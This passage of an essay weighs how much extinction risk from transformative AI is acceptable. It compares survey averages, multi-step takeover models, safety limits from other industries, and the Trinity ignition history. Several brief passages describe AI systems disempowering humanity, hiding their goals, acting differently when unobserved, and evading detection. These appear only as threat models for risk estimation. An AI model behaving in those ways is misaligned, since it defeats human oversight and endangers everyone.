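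Someone who relies on the surveys and accepts a risk of up to 15% would build transformative AI if they used the researchers' median estimate of 10%, but not if they used the mean of 18.3%. If they consider every respondent equally likely to be right, they should use the mean. To give the highest answers less weight, they need a reason to distrust those answers other than their size.

Averaging the risk alone can mislead if the benefit varies with it, as Jones expects. Suppose the world is worth 100 without AI and 0 after extinction. AI will turn out to be either harmless and useless, leaving that value at 100, or powerful, with a 50% risk of extinction and a value of 180 if it succeeds. If the two are equally likely, the average risk is 25% and the average value of success is 140, which suggests that building AI is worth 0.75 × 140 = 105. The correct figure is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 180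 = 95, which is less than 100, so building it is a mistake.

### Bates and the product of uncertain steps

Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) argues that "means are misleading" when several uncertain things must all happen before a disaster. Bates, whose background is in health economics, used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that breaks an AI takeover into six steps. He asked 42 people for the probability of each step, assuming that someone builds AI with general human abilities. For example, they gave an average probability of 73% that aligned systems would at first be much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones, and 57% that the AI would go on to disempower nearly everyone. Multiplying the six averages gives a risk of 18.7%. When he asked for the total risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

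Bates then used simulations to combine different possible values for the steps, and got a best estimate of 1.6%. He concluded that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. A smaller example shows why. Suppose a disaster needs three steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Of the eight possible combinations, one has three high probabilities and a risk of 73%, three have two high probabilities and a risk of 8.1%, and the other four have a risk of 0.9% or less. One unlikely step makes the disaster much less likely, and two almost rule it out.

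Half the combinations in this example are below 1%, but their mean is 12.5%, the product of the three 50% averages. The mean of a product equals the product of the means when the steps are independent, so if the simulated values follow the survey's answers independently, their mean should also be about 18.7%. Bates's 1.6% is a geometric average of the odds, which very low results pull down sharply. In the three-step example, a geometric average of the risks would be 2.7%. Such averages can be useful for combining several people's forecasts, but they are the wrong input for the threshold rule. A person with a threshold of 5% should refuse a gamble with a mean risk of 18.7%, even if the true risk is very likely below 3%.

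The steps may not be independent either. If AI proves hard to align, it may also prove hard to stop. In the three-step example, if the probabilities were always all high or all low, the mean would rise from 12.5% to 36.5%. Bates also assumes the takeover can happen in only one way. Five independent routes to disaster, each with a 1.6% risk, would give a combined risk of 7.7%. He acknowledges that his results hold only under specific assumptions about how the steps fit together. He also doesn't call 1.6% negligible, and would think very hard before donating bone marrow to save a stranger if the donation carried that risk of death.

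Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start instead with the ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals could keep it from destroying people, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail, so this estimate also multiplies uncertain probabilities. If each protection has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is about 6%.

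But the first two protections work only by preventing powerful AI from existing, so a person deciding whether to build it can't count them. The other two, each failing half the time, leave a risk of 25%. For the risk to fall to 2%, each could fail no more than about 14% of the time. They would also have to fail independently, which is doubtful if a system with hostile goals would try to avoid detection.

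### Testing before deciding

Bates's practical advice, to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, is better than his 1.6% figure. The mean is the right guide for someone who has to decide today, but it doesn't measure how much they would gain by learning more first.

In the earlier case, where success is worth 1 and not building is worth 0.95, a test could reveal whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%. People could then build only if it is 0.1%.

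| Choice | Value if the risk is 0.1% | Value if the risk is 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Never build | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Use a perfect test first | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Use a test that misses a fifth of dangerous systems | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Testing first is the best choice even though it can delay the benefits. It remains better than never building as long as the delay reduces the value of success by less than about 4.9%. If each year of delay reduced that value by 0.76%, the share of humanity that dies annually, the test could take about six years.

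A test that always passes safe systems must catch at least two-thirds of dangerous ones to justify building those that pass. If it misses more than a third, the mean risk of a system that passes is still above 5%, and people should refuse to build it whatever the result. False alarms do less harm, because rejecting a safe system loses about 0.05, while accepting a dangerous one loses 0.15. A developer could therefore reasonably tolerate several false alarms to avoid one miss.

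A test that distinguishes a 0.1% extinction risk from a 20% one has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the system hides goals of its own or behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved, because the risk can't be measured through repeated trials. Bates thinks the best early sign is whether alignment turns out to be easy, and says few people have tried to quantify that. A test is also useful only if some result could change the decision. Someone who accepts at most a 5% risk and is choosing between building now and never would decide against building whether the risk was 10% or 20%, so learning which it is wouldn't help them.

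### When the calculation is wrong

A test or a safety argument might one day give a very low risk. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why such a number shouldn't be taken at face value. The argument behind it may be flawed, so the total probability of disaster is

P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in 100. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated risk. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so a more precise calculation would barely change the total. Ord and his colleagues applied this reasoning to the safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, and it applies equally to the calculation that the first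 atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere.

The second probability matters as well as the first because a flaw doesn't have to be fatal. The paper discusses mistakes in the theory, the model and the arithmetic. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the predicted energy because its designers had treated one form of lithium as inert.

An AI company's safety calculation would be much less reliable than a physicist's. Suppose the company calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the calculation rests on a false assumption, in which case the risk would be 10%. The total risk is then about 0.5%. To get it below 0.1%, the company would have to bring the chance of a false assumption under 1%. A second safety argument would help if it didn't depend on the same assumption.

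Very high estimates need the same correction. Someone with an argument that AI is 99% certain to kill everyone might admit a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and put the risk at 5% if it is. Their p should then be about 71%. Musk's and Amodei's estimates come from judgment rather than a precise calculation, so there is no single argument to correct, and allowing for error could move their estimates in either direction.

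### Rules for unknown odds

Some people refuse to give a probability. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a questionnaire that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet sent to 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three professors of mathematics put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60% to 80%. Others called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group said far too little is known to make an estimate.

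People often prefer known odds to unknown ones, which is called ambiguity aversion. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color wins, although they have no reason to think either color is more common in the second. Someone with this aversion might accept surgery with a well-established 10% risk of death, but refuse an AI whose risk could be anywhere between 0.1% and 20%.

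The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized this in 1989 with a rule under which a person judges each option by its expected value under the least favorable odds they consider credible. In the running case, that means assuming a 20% risk, so building is worth 0.80 and not building is better. A milder version uses a weighted average of the best and worst odds. With a risk threshold of 5%, a person would build only if they gave the worst odds less than about a quarter of the weight.

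A stricter rule ignores probabilities and compares only the worst possible outcomes. It gives no reason to prefer building transformative AI or not building it, because the worst outcomes are equally bad. The AI might kill everyone, but so might nuclear war or an engineered plague if nobody builds it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. He argues that acting and not acting both carry risks, so a rule that forbids every serious risk forbids every option.

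The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that worst-case reasoning makes sense only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. A comfortable thirty-year-old who thinks the world is safe without AI might meet all three conditions. Someone who is dying doesn't meet the second, because the cautious option guarantees them very little.

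Even the rule that judges each option by its worst credible odds can recommend the gamble if the alternative is uncertain too. Suppose people care only about surviving the century, and a successful AI would remove every other danger. Dividing and multiplying Ord's figures by three puts the risk from those dangers between 3% and 25%. The worst credible odds of survival are then 80% with AI and 75% without it, so the rule recommends building. The average risk from AI, 10.05%, is higher than Ord's central 9% for the other dangers, so someone using those figures would refuse the gamble, even though the rule meant for cautious people recommends it.

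Putting the burden of proof on developers avoids some of these difficulties. They can't build the AI until they show that its risk is below a stated limit, so people wait if the evidence is inconclusive. Companies also have a reason to pay for the tests, since they can't profit until a system passes. The limit has to be above zero, because nobody could prove that a technology carries no risk. Regulators also need to say what happens if the necessary evidence can only come from building the system. Bostrom expects most safety progress to come after the system is built, so regulators might allow construction under close control and require the proof before launch.

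Cappelen and colleagues instead ask people who doubt the danger to explain how humanity would survive. If the doubters can't, their optimism lacks support, but it doesn't follow that everyone should stop building transformative AI. That also depends on the benefits and on what happens if nobody builds it.

### When the most optimistic company decides

The discussion so far has assumed one decision-maker. If several companies could each build transformative AI, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk may decide for everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

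Suppose ten companies all have a threshold of 5%, and a careful reading of all the evidence would give a mean risk of 10%. None of them should build. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly putting the risk below 5%, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

With twenty companies, each right nine times out of ten, the chance that at least one builds the AI would be 88%. No company in this example is reckless or wants the benefits more than the others do.

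The paper's remedy is for each actor to give weight to the others' judgment. A company that is the only one willing to proceed should ask what the others have noticed before assuming they are timid. If the ten companies agreed to build only when at least six judged the risk acceptable, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 65% to about one in 6,800. Both figures assume that the companies make mistakes independently, which is unlikely because they read the same research and hire from one another. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 10% with or without the agreement.

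The same problem arises in reverse when many parties each have a veto. If the AI is safe enough to build, but each of ten governments has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly thinking otherwise, the probability that at least one blocks it is again 65%.

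## The risks accepted from other technologies

Reactors, chemical plants and aircraft can also kill people who have no say in how they are run. Regulators have set numerical limits on that risk, which offer an outside benchmark for an AI risk of a few percent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But the AI risk p is a one-time probability, while most regulators state their limits per year, per flight hour or per reactor, so the numbers have to be converted before they can be compared.

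### What each limit measures

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two goals, as policy rather than regulation, for people living near a nuclear plant. Under these goals, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbor's risk of sudden death from other accidents, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Around that time, roughly one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year and one in 500 died of cancer. The goals therefore limit the added annual risk of death to about one in 2 million from reactor accidents and one in 500,000 from cancer.

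In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed a goal for the reactor itself of less than one large fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years, according to the agency's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). At exactly that rate, 400 reactors would have one melt every 25 years on average. A plant can meet both this goal and the far stricter goals for the risk to its neighbors, because a melted core need not kill anyone outside the plant if the containment building holds.

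Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets limits on the risk of death from work activities in general. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the highest tolerable risk at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public exposed for the benefit of society. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between these limits, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE first published these principles in 1988 and says it still relies on them.

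The risks in most industries are well below the upper limits, so the limits mostly serve to rule out unusually high risks. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, and in the late 1990s gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year.

Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States require the maker of a large airliner to show that each kind of catastrophic system failure is extremely improbable, which official guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. The guidance starts from an old accident record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, a tenth of them due to faulty systems. That gives one in 10 million per hour for all system failures together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about a hundred ways, and divided by a hundred. Someone who spent 20 hours a year in aircraft that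 only just met the standard would have a one in 500,000 chance of dying from a system failure that year.

### The AI risk in the same units

Suppose transformative AI carries a 2% risk of extinction, spread evenly over ten years. Each person's yearly risk r then satisfies

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.98,

which makes r about 0.2%, or 1 in 500. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 164 million, or about 16 million a year. Ordinary causes kill about 62 million people a year, so the AI would raise the average person's risk of death by about a quarter.

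| Limit | Risk per person per year | 2% over ten years exceeds it by | One-time risk over ten years that would just meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, workers | 1 in 1,000 | 2 times | 1% |
| HSE, public | 1 in 10,000 | 20 times | 0.1% |
| NRC, cancer | About 1 in 500,000 | 1,000 times | 0.002% |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 2,000 times | 0.001% |
| NRC, sudden death | About 1 in 2 million | 4,000 times | 0.0005% |

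A 2% extinction risk is too high even for the AI companies' own employees, if they count as workers who have chosen a dangerous job. Spread over ten years, it would give them an annual risk of death about 43 times that of working on a British building site in 1999–2000.

A 2% risk spread over forty years is still about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times HSE's limit for the public. It would have to be spread over two centuries to meet that limit. If most of the danger came in the year of the launch, the risk in that year would be close to 1 in 50. NRC (1998) raises a similar problem with its own goals, which are annual averages. Some reactor maintenance makes an accident much more likely for a short time, and the document suggests that such periods may need their own limit.

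Comparing AI with aviation by the hour can mislead, because passengers spend a few hours a year in the air, while everyone would be exposed to the AI for all 8,760 hours. A 2% extinction risk over ten years is about one in 4.4 million per hour, a little over twice the one in 10 million per flight hour for all of an airliner's system failures.

### Imposed risks and large accidents

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from people's behavior how much risk they accept. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure from various activities and compared them with the benefits in money. For a similar benefit, people accepted roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing and hunting, as from those imposed on them, such as electricity supply.

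The risks people tolerate also depend on what they know and what alternatives they have, so Starr's ratio doesn't directly measure what they would agree to. HSE's limits imply a much smaller ratio, since they allow a worker to face only ten times the risk of a member of the public. If a person would choose to take a risk of 1 in 500 a year for the benefits of AI, the acceptable imposed risk would be 1 in 5,000 a year under HSE's ratio and 1 in 500,000 under Starr's.

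Many safety rules also require accidents that could kill more people to be less likely, though they differ on how much less. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year at a single site. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, extends that limit so that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times less likely. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites require such an accident to be a hundred times less likely.

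| Deaths in one accident, at least | HSE's limit, extended in proportion | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 a year | 1 in 250 million a year |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 a year | 1 in 25 billion a year |

Under the British rule, each death counts the same whether people die together or separately, while the Dutch rule gives extra weight to large accidents. Under the withdrawn guidance, inspectors were supposed to use the average number of deaths, because research had cast doubt on adding a penalty for larger accidents. The NRC's advisory committee had proposed a mild penalty in 1980, with a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If the coefficient is an exponent, as is usual, 1,000 early deaths in one accident would count as 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000.

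Applied to all of humanity, this coefficient would make extinction about 96 times as bad as the same number of separate deaths. In Jones's model, that would lower the acceptable risk for 10% growth at γ = 2 from 4.9% to about 0.05%. But the committee was thinking of reactor accidents, and nothing in its proposal justifies using the coefficient for an event millions of times as large.

Extending HSE's line to 8.2 billion deaths gives a limit of one in 820 billion a year, but the line was never meant for risks of that scale. HSE says the 50-death criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations. It came from a study of the plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable. A larger accident at one plant kills more people without making the plant more useful, whereas an AI that put everyone at risk might also benefit everyone. Reducing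 the permitted risk in proportion to the number of deaths is too strict for AI if it ignores this difference. Limits on each individual's risk avoid this problem, but they don't account for extinction being especially bad.

### Russell's limit

Stuart Russell bases an acceptable risk of extinction on the risk accepted for nuclear meltdowns. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes him as saying that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". He doesn't say that the extinction figure is annual, but the comparison only makes sense if it is. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports Russell's limit as one in 100 million,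 about the same as the risk from an asteroid, but gives his starting figure for meltdowns as one in a million a year.

Both versions of the meltdown figure are much lower than the goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year that the NRC's advisers proposed in 1980. If each of the 400 reactors in the earlier example had a 1 in 10 million risk per year, there would be one meltdown every 25,000 years on average. The world has had several since 1979. Russell may have had newer reactors in mind, since their designers calculate much lower risks than the 1980 goal, but people have lived with a higher risk than his baseline.

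His multiplier of 100,000 to a million doesn't match the estimates beside it either. The article reports that Amodei put the chance of catastrophic harm at 25%, Musk at 20% and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at 10%. Spread over ten years, these come to about 1% to 3% a year. That is 1 million to 3 million times Russell's limit if he means one in 100 million, and 10 million to 28 million times if he means one in a billion. The multiplier he gives fits an extinction risk of only about 0.1% a year.

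The limit is easier to defend on its own than as a deduction from meltdowns, because few people would refuse large benefits to avoid so small a risk. At one in 100 million a year, AI would cause 82 deaths a year on average in a world of 8.2 billion, and each person's risk would be a hundredth of what HSE considers broadly acceptable. At the stricter end, the average would be about eight deaths a year.

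Showing that a system met the limit would be much harder. Ord and his colleagues pointed out that a safety argument may be flawed. A developer who claimed a risk of one in 100 million would therefore need to be almost certain of the reasoning behind it. If there were a 1% chance of a flaw, and the risk with a flaw were 1 in 10,000 a year, the total risk would be about one in a million a year, a hundred times the limit. For now, Russell's limit would probably ban any system that could plausibly kill everyone. He may welcome that, since he wants developers to prove that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold before they deploy a product.

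### Larger benefits, astronauts and nuclear weapons

Someone who accepts a risk of a few percent can reply that the limits govern activities with far smaller benefits than a cure for most diseases. This reply has some support from Starr, who found that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit. HSE puts the risk of death from electricity at around one in a million a year. A risk of 1 in 500 is 2,000 times as high, so by Starr's rule people would accept it from something about 13 times as beneficial as electricity. But the rule is a rough pattern in a handful of activities, none of which could have killed everyone.

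Accepting the AI also looks less unreasonable under HSE's own valuation of life than it does in the table. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, though it thought higher values were appropriate for risks that people particularly dislike. At £1 million per death, a yearly risk of 1 in 500 costs each person the equivalent of £2,000 a year. Many people would pay more than that for much longer and healthier lives.

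HSE would still rule the activity out unless there were exceptional reasons to allow it, because it treats risks above the upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits. It bases the limit on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, so nobody should bear a very high risk for other people's gain. That reason is weaker if the people at risk also benefit, as they would if AI cured diseases everywhere. But it still applies fully to anyone who would gain little, such as people too poor to get the treatments or too old to live until they arrived.

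Safety limits also take account of other ways to get the same benefit. In 1980 the NRC's advisers estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generated. For a nuclear plant producing the same amount of electricity, they proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. The alternatives to transformative AI are narrower AI and ordinary medical research, so the size of its benefits alone can't justify the risk.

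Patients and astronauts accept a risk of death of a percent or so. Planned heart bypass operations kill roughly one or two patients in a hundred, and two of the 135 space shuttle flights killed their crews, a rate of 1.5%. Axios' claim about drugs is too sweeping, because a dying patient may reasonably take a drug with a 10% risk of death.

Astronauts choose to accept the risks of spaceflight, and the limits on risk are much stricter for bystanders, who haven't made that choice. NASA asked the makers of its newer commercial capsules to keep the risk of losing a crew to 1 in 270 per mission. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, allows each member of the public at most a one-in-a-million chance of death or serious injury per launch. Most of the people at risk from AI are like these bystanders. An astronaut's willingness to fly is evidence that a 1% risk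 can be reasonable for a volunteer, but it wouldn't justify a space agency in imposing the same risk on a nearby town.

Nuclear weapons are a better precedent, because governments have imposed the risk of nuclear war on everyone for decades without keeping it below any stated limit. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If there were a 0.5% chance each year of a war that would kill a tenth of humanity, the average person's risk of dying in one would be 1 in 2,000 a year, five times HSE's limit for the public. HSE acknowledges that people may tolerate different risks in peace and war.

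The precedent of nuclear weapons shows that societies can tolerate risks far above the limits they set for industry. It is weaker evidence that they were right to do so, since governments may have been trapped in an arms race, much as Russell describes the AI companies. Supporters of nuclear weapons also argue that deterrence prevents wars, so they would say the weapons lower the total risk. A similar defense of AI would have to show that AI removes more danger than it adds. Ord also estimates that nuclear war is much less likely than AI to kill everyone. He puts the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 for the century, or about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is one two-hundredth of the yearly risk in the AI example.

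### Limits in AI rules

AI rules rarely set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the risk that people lose control of a model. Companies that sign it must explain how they decide whether such risks are acceptable and define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. They may also estimate probabilities, but the code doesn't require this or set a maximum probability.

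A Californian law passed in September 2025 defines catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident. HSE's criterion for large accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a maximum frequency, while the Californian law sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material".

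The companies' frameworks rely on capabilities too. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's, from 2023, which rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The highest of the four ratings became the model's overall rating and determined whether OpenAI could release it. Anthropic and Google adopted similar frameworks. These ratings indicate how much damage a model might be able to do. To turn them into a probability of extinction, someone would also have to estimate how likely the model is to cause that damage and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

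Companies have a good reason to avoid such a number, because nobody knows how to calculate it reliably. According to the NRC's history, reactor regulators also had no method for calculating the overall risk from American reactors until 1975. They assumed unfavorable conditions, required several layers of protection and judged whether there was "no undue risk", without saying how much risk they were accepting. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the agency's advisers recommended numerical goals as useful yardsticks, although they expected engineering judgment to remain the main basis for many decisions.

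AI regulators could likewise set a limit before anyone can measure the risk precisely. A limit would at least force a developer who expects a 2% chance of extinction to state and defend that figure, instead of only describing the model's capabilities. Russell told NDTV, in *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. He also said that the head of one AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate.

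## The atmospheric-ignition calculation before the Trinity test

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to ask whether exploding it might kill everyone. They tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, under the code name Trinity. According to an often repeated story, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had decided to stop the work if the chance of destroying the world was above three in a million. If the story is true, this is a rare case of someone choosing a p* before a real gamble, and his limit was about 6,700 times stricter than Aaronson's 2%.

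### From Berkeley to the desert

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer to work on the theory of the atomic bomb, which releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. Edward Teller was already thinking about a far more powerful weapon, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would make nuclei of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, fuse. He then asked whether the same heat could fuse the nuclei of nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Each fusion would release a great deal of energy, which might make neighboring nuclei fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

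Oppenheimer took a train to see Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked out how easily two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. He described ignition as "incredibly unlikely" in a 1991 interview with the science writer John Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe said that Teller soon agreed, and that Oppenheimer did too when he returned. Bethe dates Oppenheimer's journey to 1942, as does *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), but Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) dates it to 1943.

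Wiescher and Langanke point out that the physicists couldn't rule out ignition completely because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, and the two apparently wrote an unpublished report on it in 1943. They and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in August 1946, more than a year after Trinity.

The report's 1946 date may have misled some people. Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), said that the calculations showing ignition to be impossible came only after the test. The report did come after the test, but Bethe had done his calculation three years before it.

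Matheny also repeats a claim that Enrico Fermi put the chance of ignition as high as 10%. Fermi was probably joking. Just before the test, he offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. He reportedly said that ignition would be a miracle and that he put the chance of a miracle at 10%. In *Where Is Everybody?*, Teller recalls Fermi also giving a 10% chance that people would see something travel faster than light within ten years, and calls this "the well known figure for a Fermi miracle".

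Bethe told Horgan that his only worry at Trinity was that the bomb might fail, because he had helped design the part that started the chain reaction. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash last longer than he expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Why the air doesn't burn

In very hot air, fusing nitrogen nuclei release energy and heat the nuclei around them. The nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The burning can spread only if

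energy gained from fusion > energy lost by radiation.

The sun can keep burning because its interior is not transparent, and radiation takes millions of years to get out.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy gained from fusion with the energy lost at different temperatures. Since they had no measurements of the fusion rate, they deliberately overstated it. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion. They also assumed that each fusion released as much energy as the most energetic of the likely reactions, and that all of this energy went first into heating other nuclei. Even so, the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature.

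The three physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. In a comment published in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), the historian Alex Wellerstein says the physicists found this figure uncomfortably low, given how uncertain their inputs were.

The lowest safety factor, 1.6, makes the test sound much more dangerous than it was, because it applies at a temperature far higher than any bomb could produce in the air. Bethe (1946) estimated that the air around an atomic bomb reached about a million degrees, roughly a hundred-thousandth of that temperature.

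A bomb would also have had to heat a very large volume of air. The nuclear fragments that carry the energy of fusion travel about 57 meters through air, so most of them would escape from a smaller region before heating it. Heating a sphere with a radius of 57 meters to the dangerous temperature would take the energy from fissioning more than a million kilograms of material. The report assumes that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would go into this heating, which raises the requirement to more than 100 million kilograms. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. In a sphere that large, the electrons would also lose extra energy to light through Compton scattering.

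The report nevertheless could not exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn. It also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might contaminate the atmosphere catastrophically. It called for more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the fusion rates, and found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the measurements. According to Wellerstein, Teller asked Gregory Breit's group in 1951 to redo the whole calculation before the first hydrogen bomb test, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans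 would require twenty times as much deuterium as the water contains and a bomb at least 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

### Three in a million

Few people outside the project knew about the fear of ignition until 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about it in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as writing that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in one million, and that the figure was "slightly less".

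In Buck's article, three in a million is a limit Compton set before he knew the result. Later writers often present the number as the calculated risk, and many also change it to one in three million, which is a ninth of Buck's figure. Horgan's articles, for example, give the odds as slightly less than one in three million.

Probably no calculation produced either number. Bethe calculated how fast nuclei would react, and Konopinski and his colleagues calculated a ratio of energy losses to gains. To turn these results into a probability, the physicists would have had to judge how likely their assumptions were to be badly wrong, and there is no sign that they did. It would also be quite a coincidence if an honest estimate had come out just below the limit.

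In 1975 the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated Buck's story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Nautilus reports that Bethe also denied there had ever been a three-in-a-million threshold: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Bethe's denial is stronger evidence about the calculation than about the limit, because he knew what the physics showed but wasn't in Michigan when Compton and Oppenheimer talked. By his own account, Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying, so he may well have thought in terms of odds though Bethe didn't. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by 1991 and played down the concerns that remained in 1945.

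Teller gave a less absolute account soon after the test. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not possibly ignite the atmosphere, but that the risks had been greater at Trinity because the physicists had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. In a Web of Stories interview, a physicist who worked on the problem, apparently Teller, describes the original assurance as "one in a million" and says later work improved it to one in many trillions. He may have meant the first figure loosely, but it suggests that some people on the project talked about ignition in terms of odds.

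The evidence for the limit is also weak. It rests on Buck's account alone of what Compton told her about 17 years after his conversation with Oppenheimer. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's remarks repeat his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton recalled in the memoir that he and Oppenheimer wanted further experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite. That sounds more like a demand for certainty than a willingness to accept three chances in a million.

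### How strict the limit was

Suppose Buck reported the limit correctly. The world had about 2.3 billion people at the time, so a risk of three in a million amounted to about 7,000 deaths on average. The Second World War killed more than 30,000 people a day. If every death counts equally, the risk would have been worth taking to end the war six hours sooner.

Compton evidently didn't count deaths that way. Buck quotes him as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than "to run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Anyone who believes that must think extinction is much worse than the same number of separate deaths. If Compton did set the limit, his example shows that someone with a very strong reason to build a dangerous technology may still reject a risk thousands of times smaller than a few percent.

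But he never had to give anything up to keep to the limit, because the physicists soon concluded that the danger wasn't real. We would know much more about his p* if the calculation had given a risk of one in a thousand and he had stopped the project.

The benefit of the bomb also shrank before the test. In 1942 the project's leaders feared that Hitler would get a bomb first, but Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before Trinity. Anyone weighing a real risk of extinction against that benefit should then have lowered the limit or called off the test. There is no sign that anyone reconsidered the limit. Most of the physicists went ahead because they thought there was no risk, so Trinity is a poor example of people knowingly accepting a small risk of extinction for a large gain.

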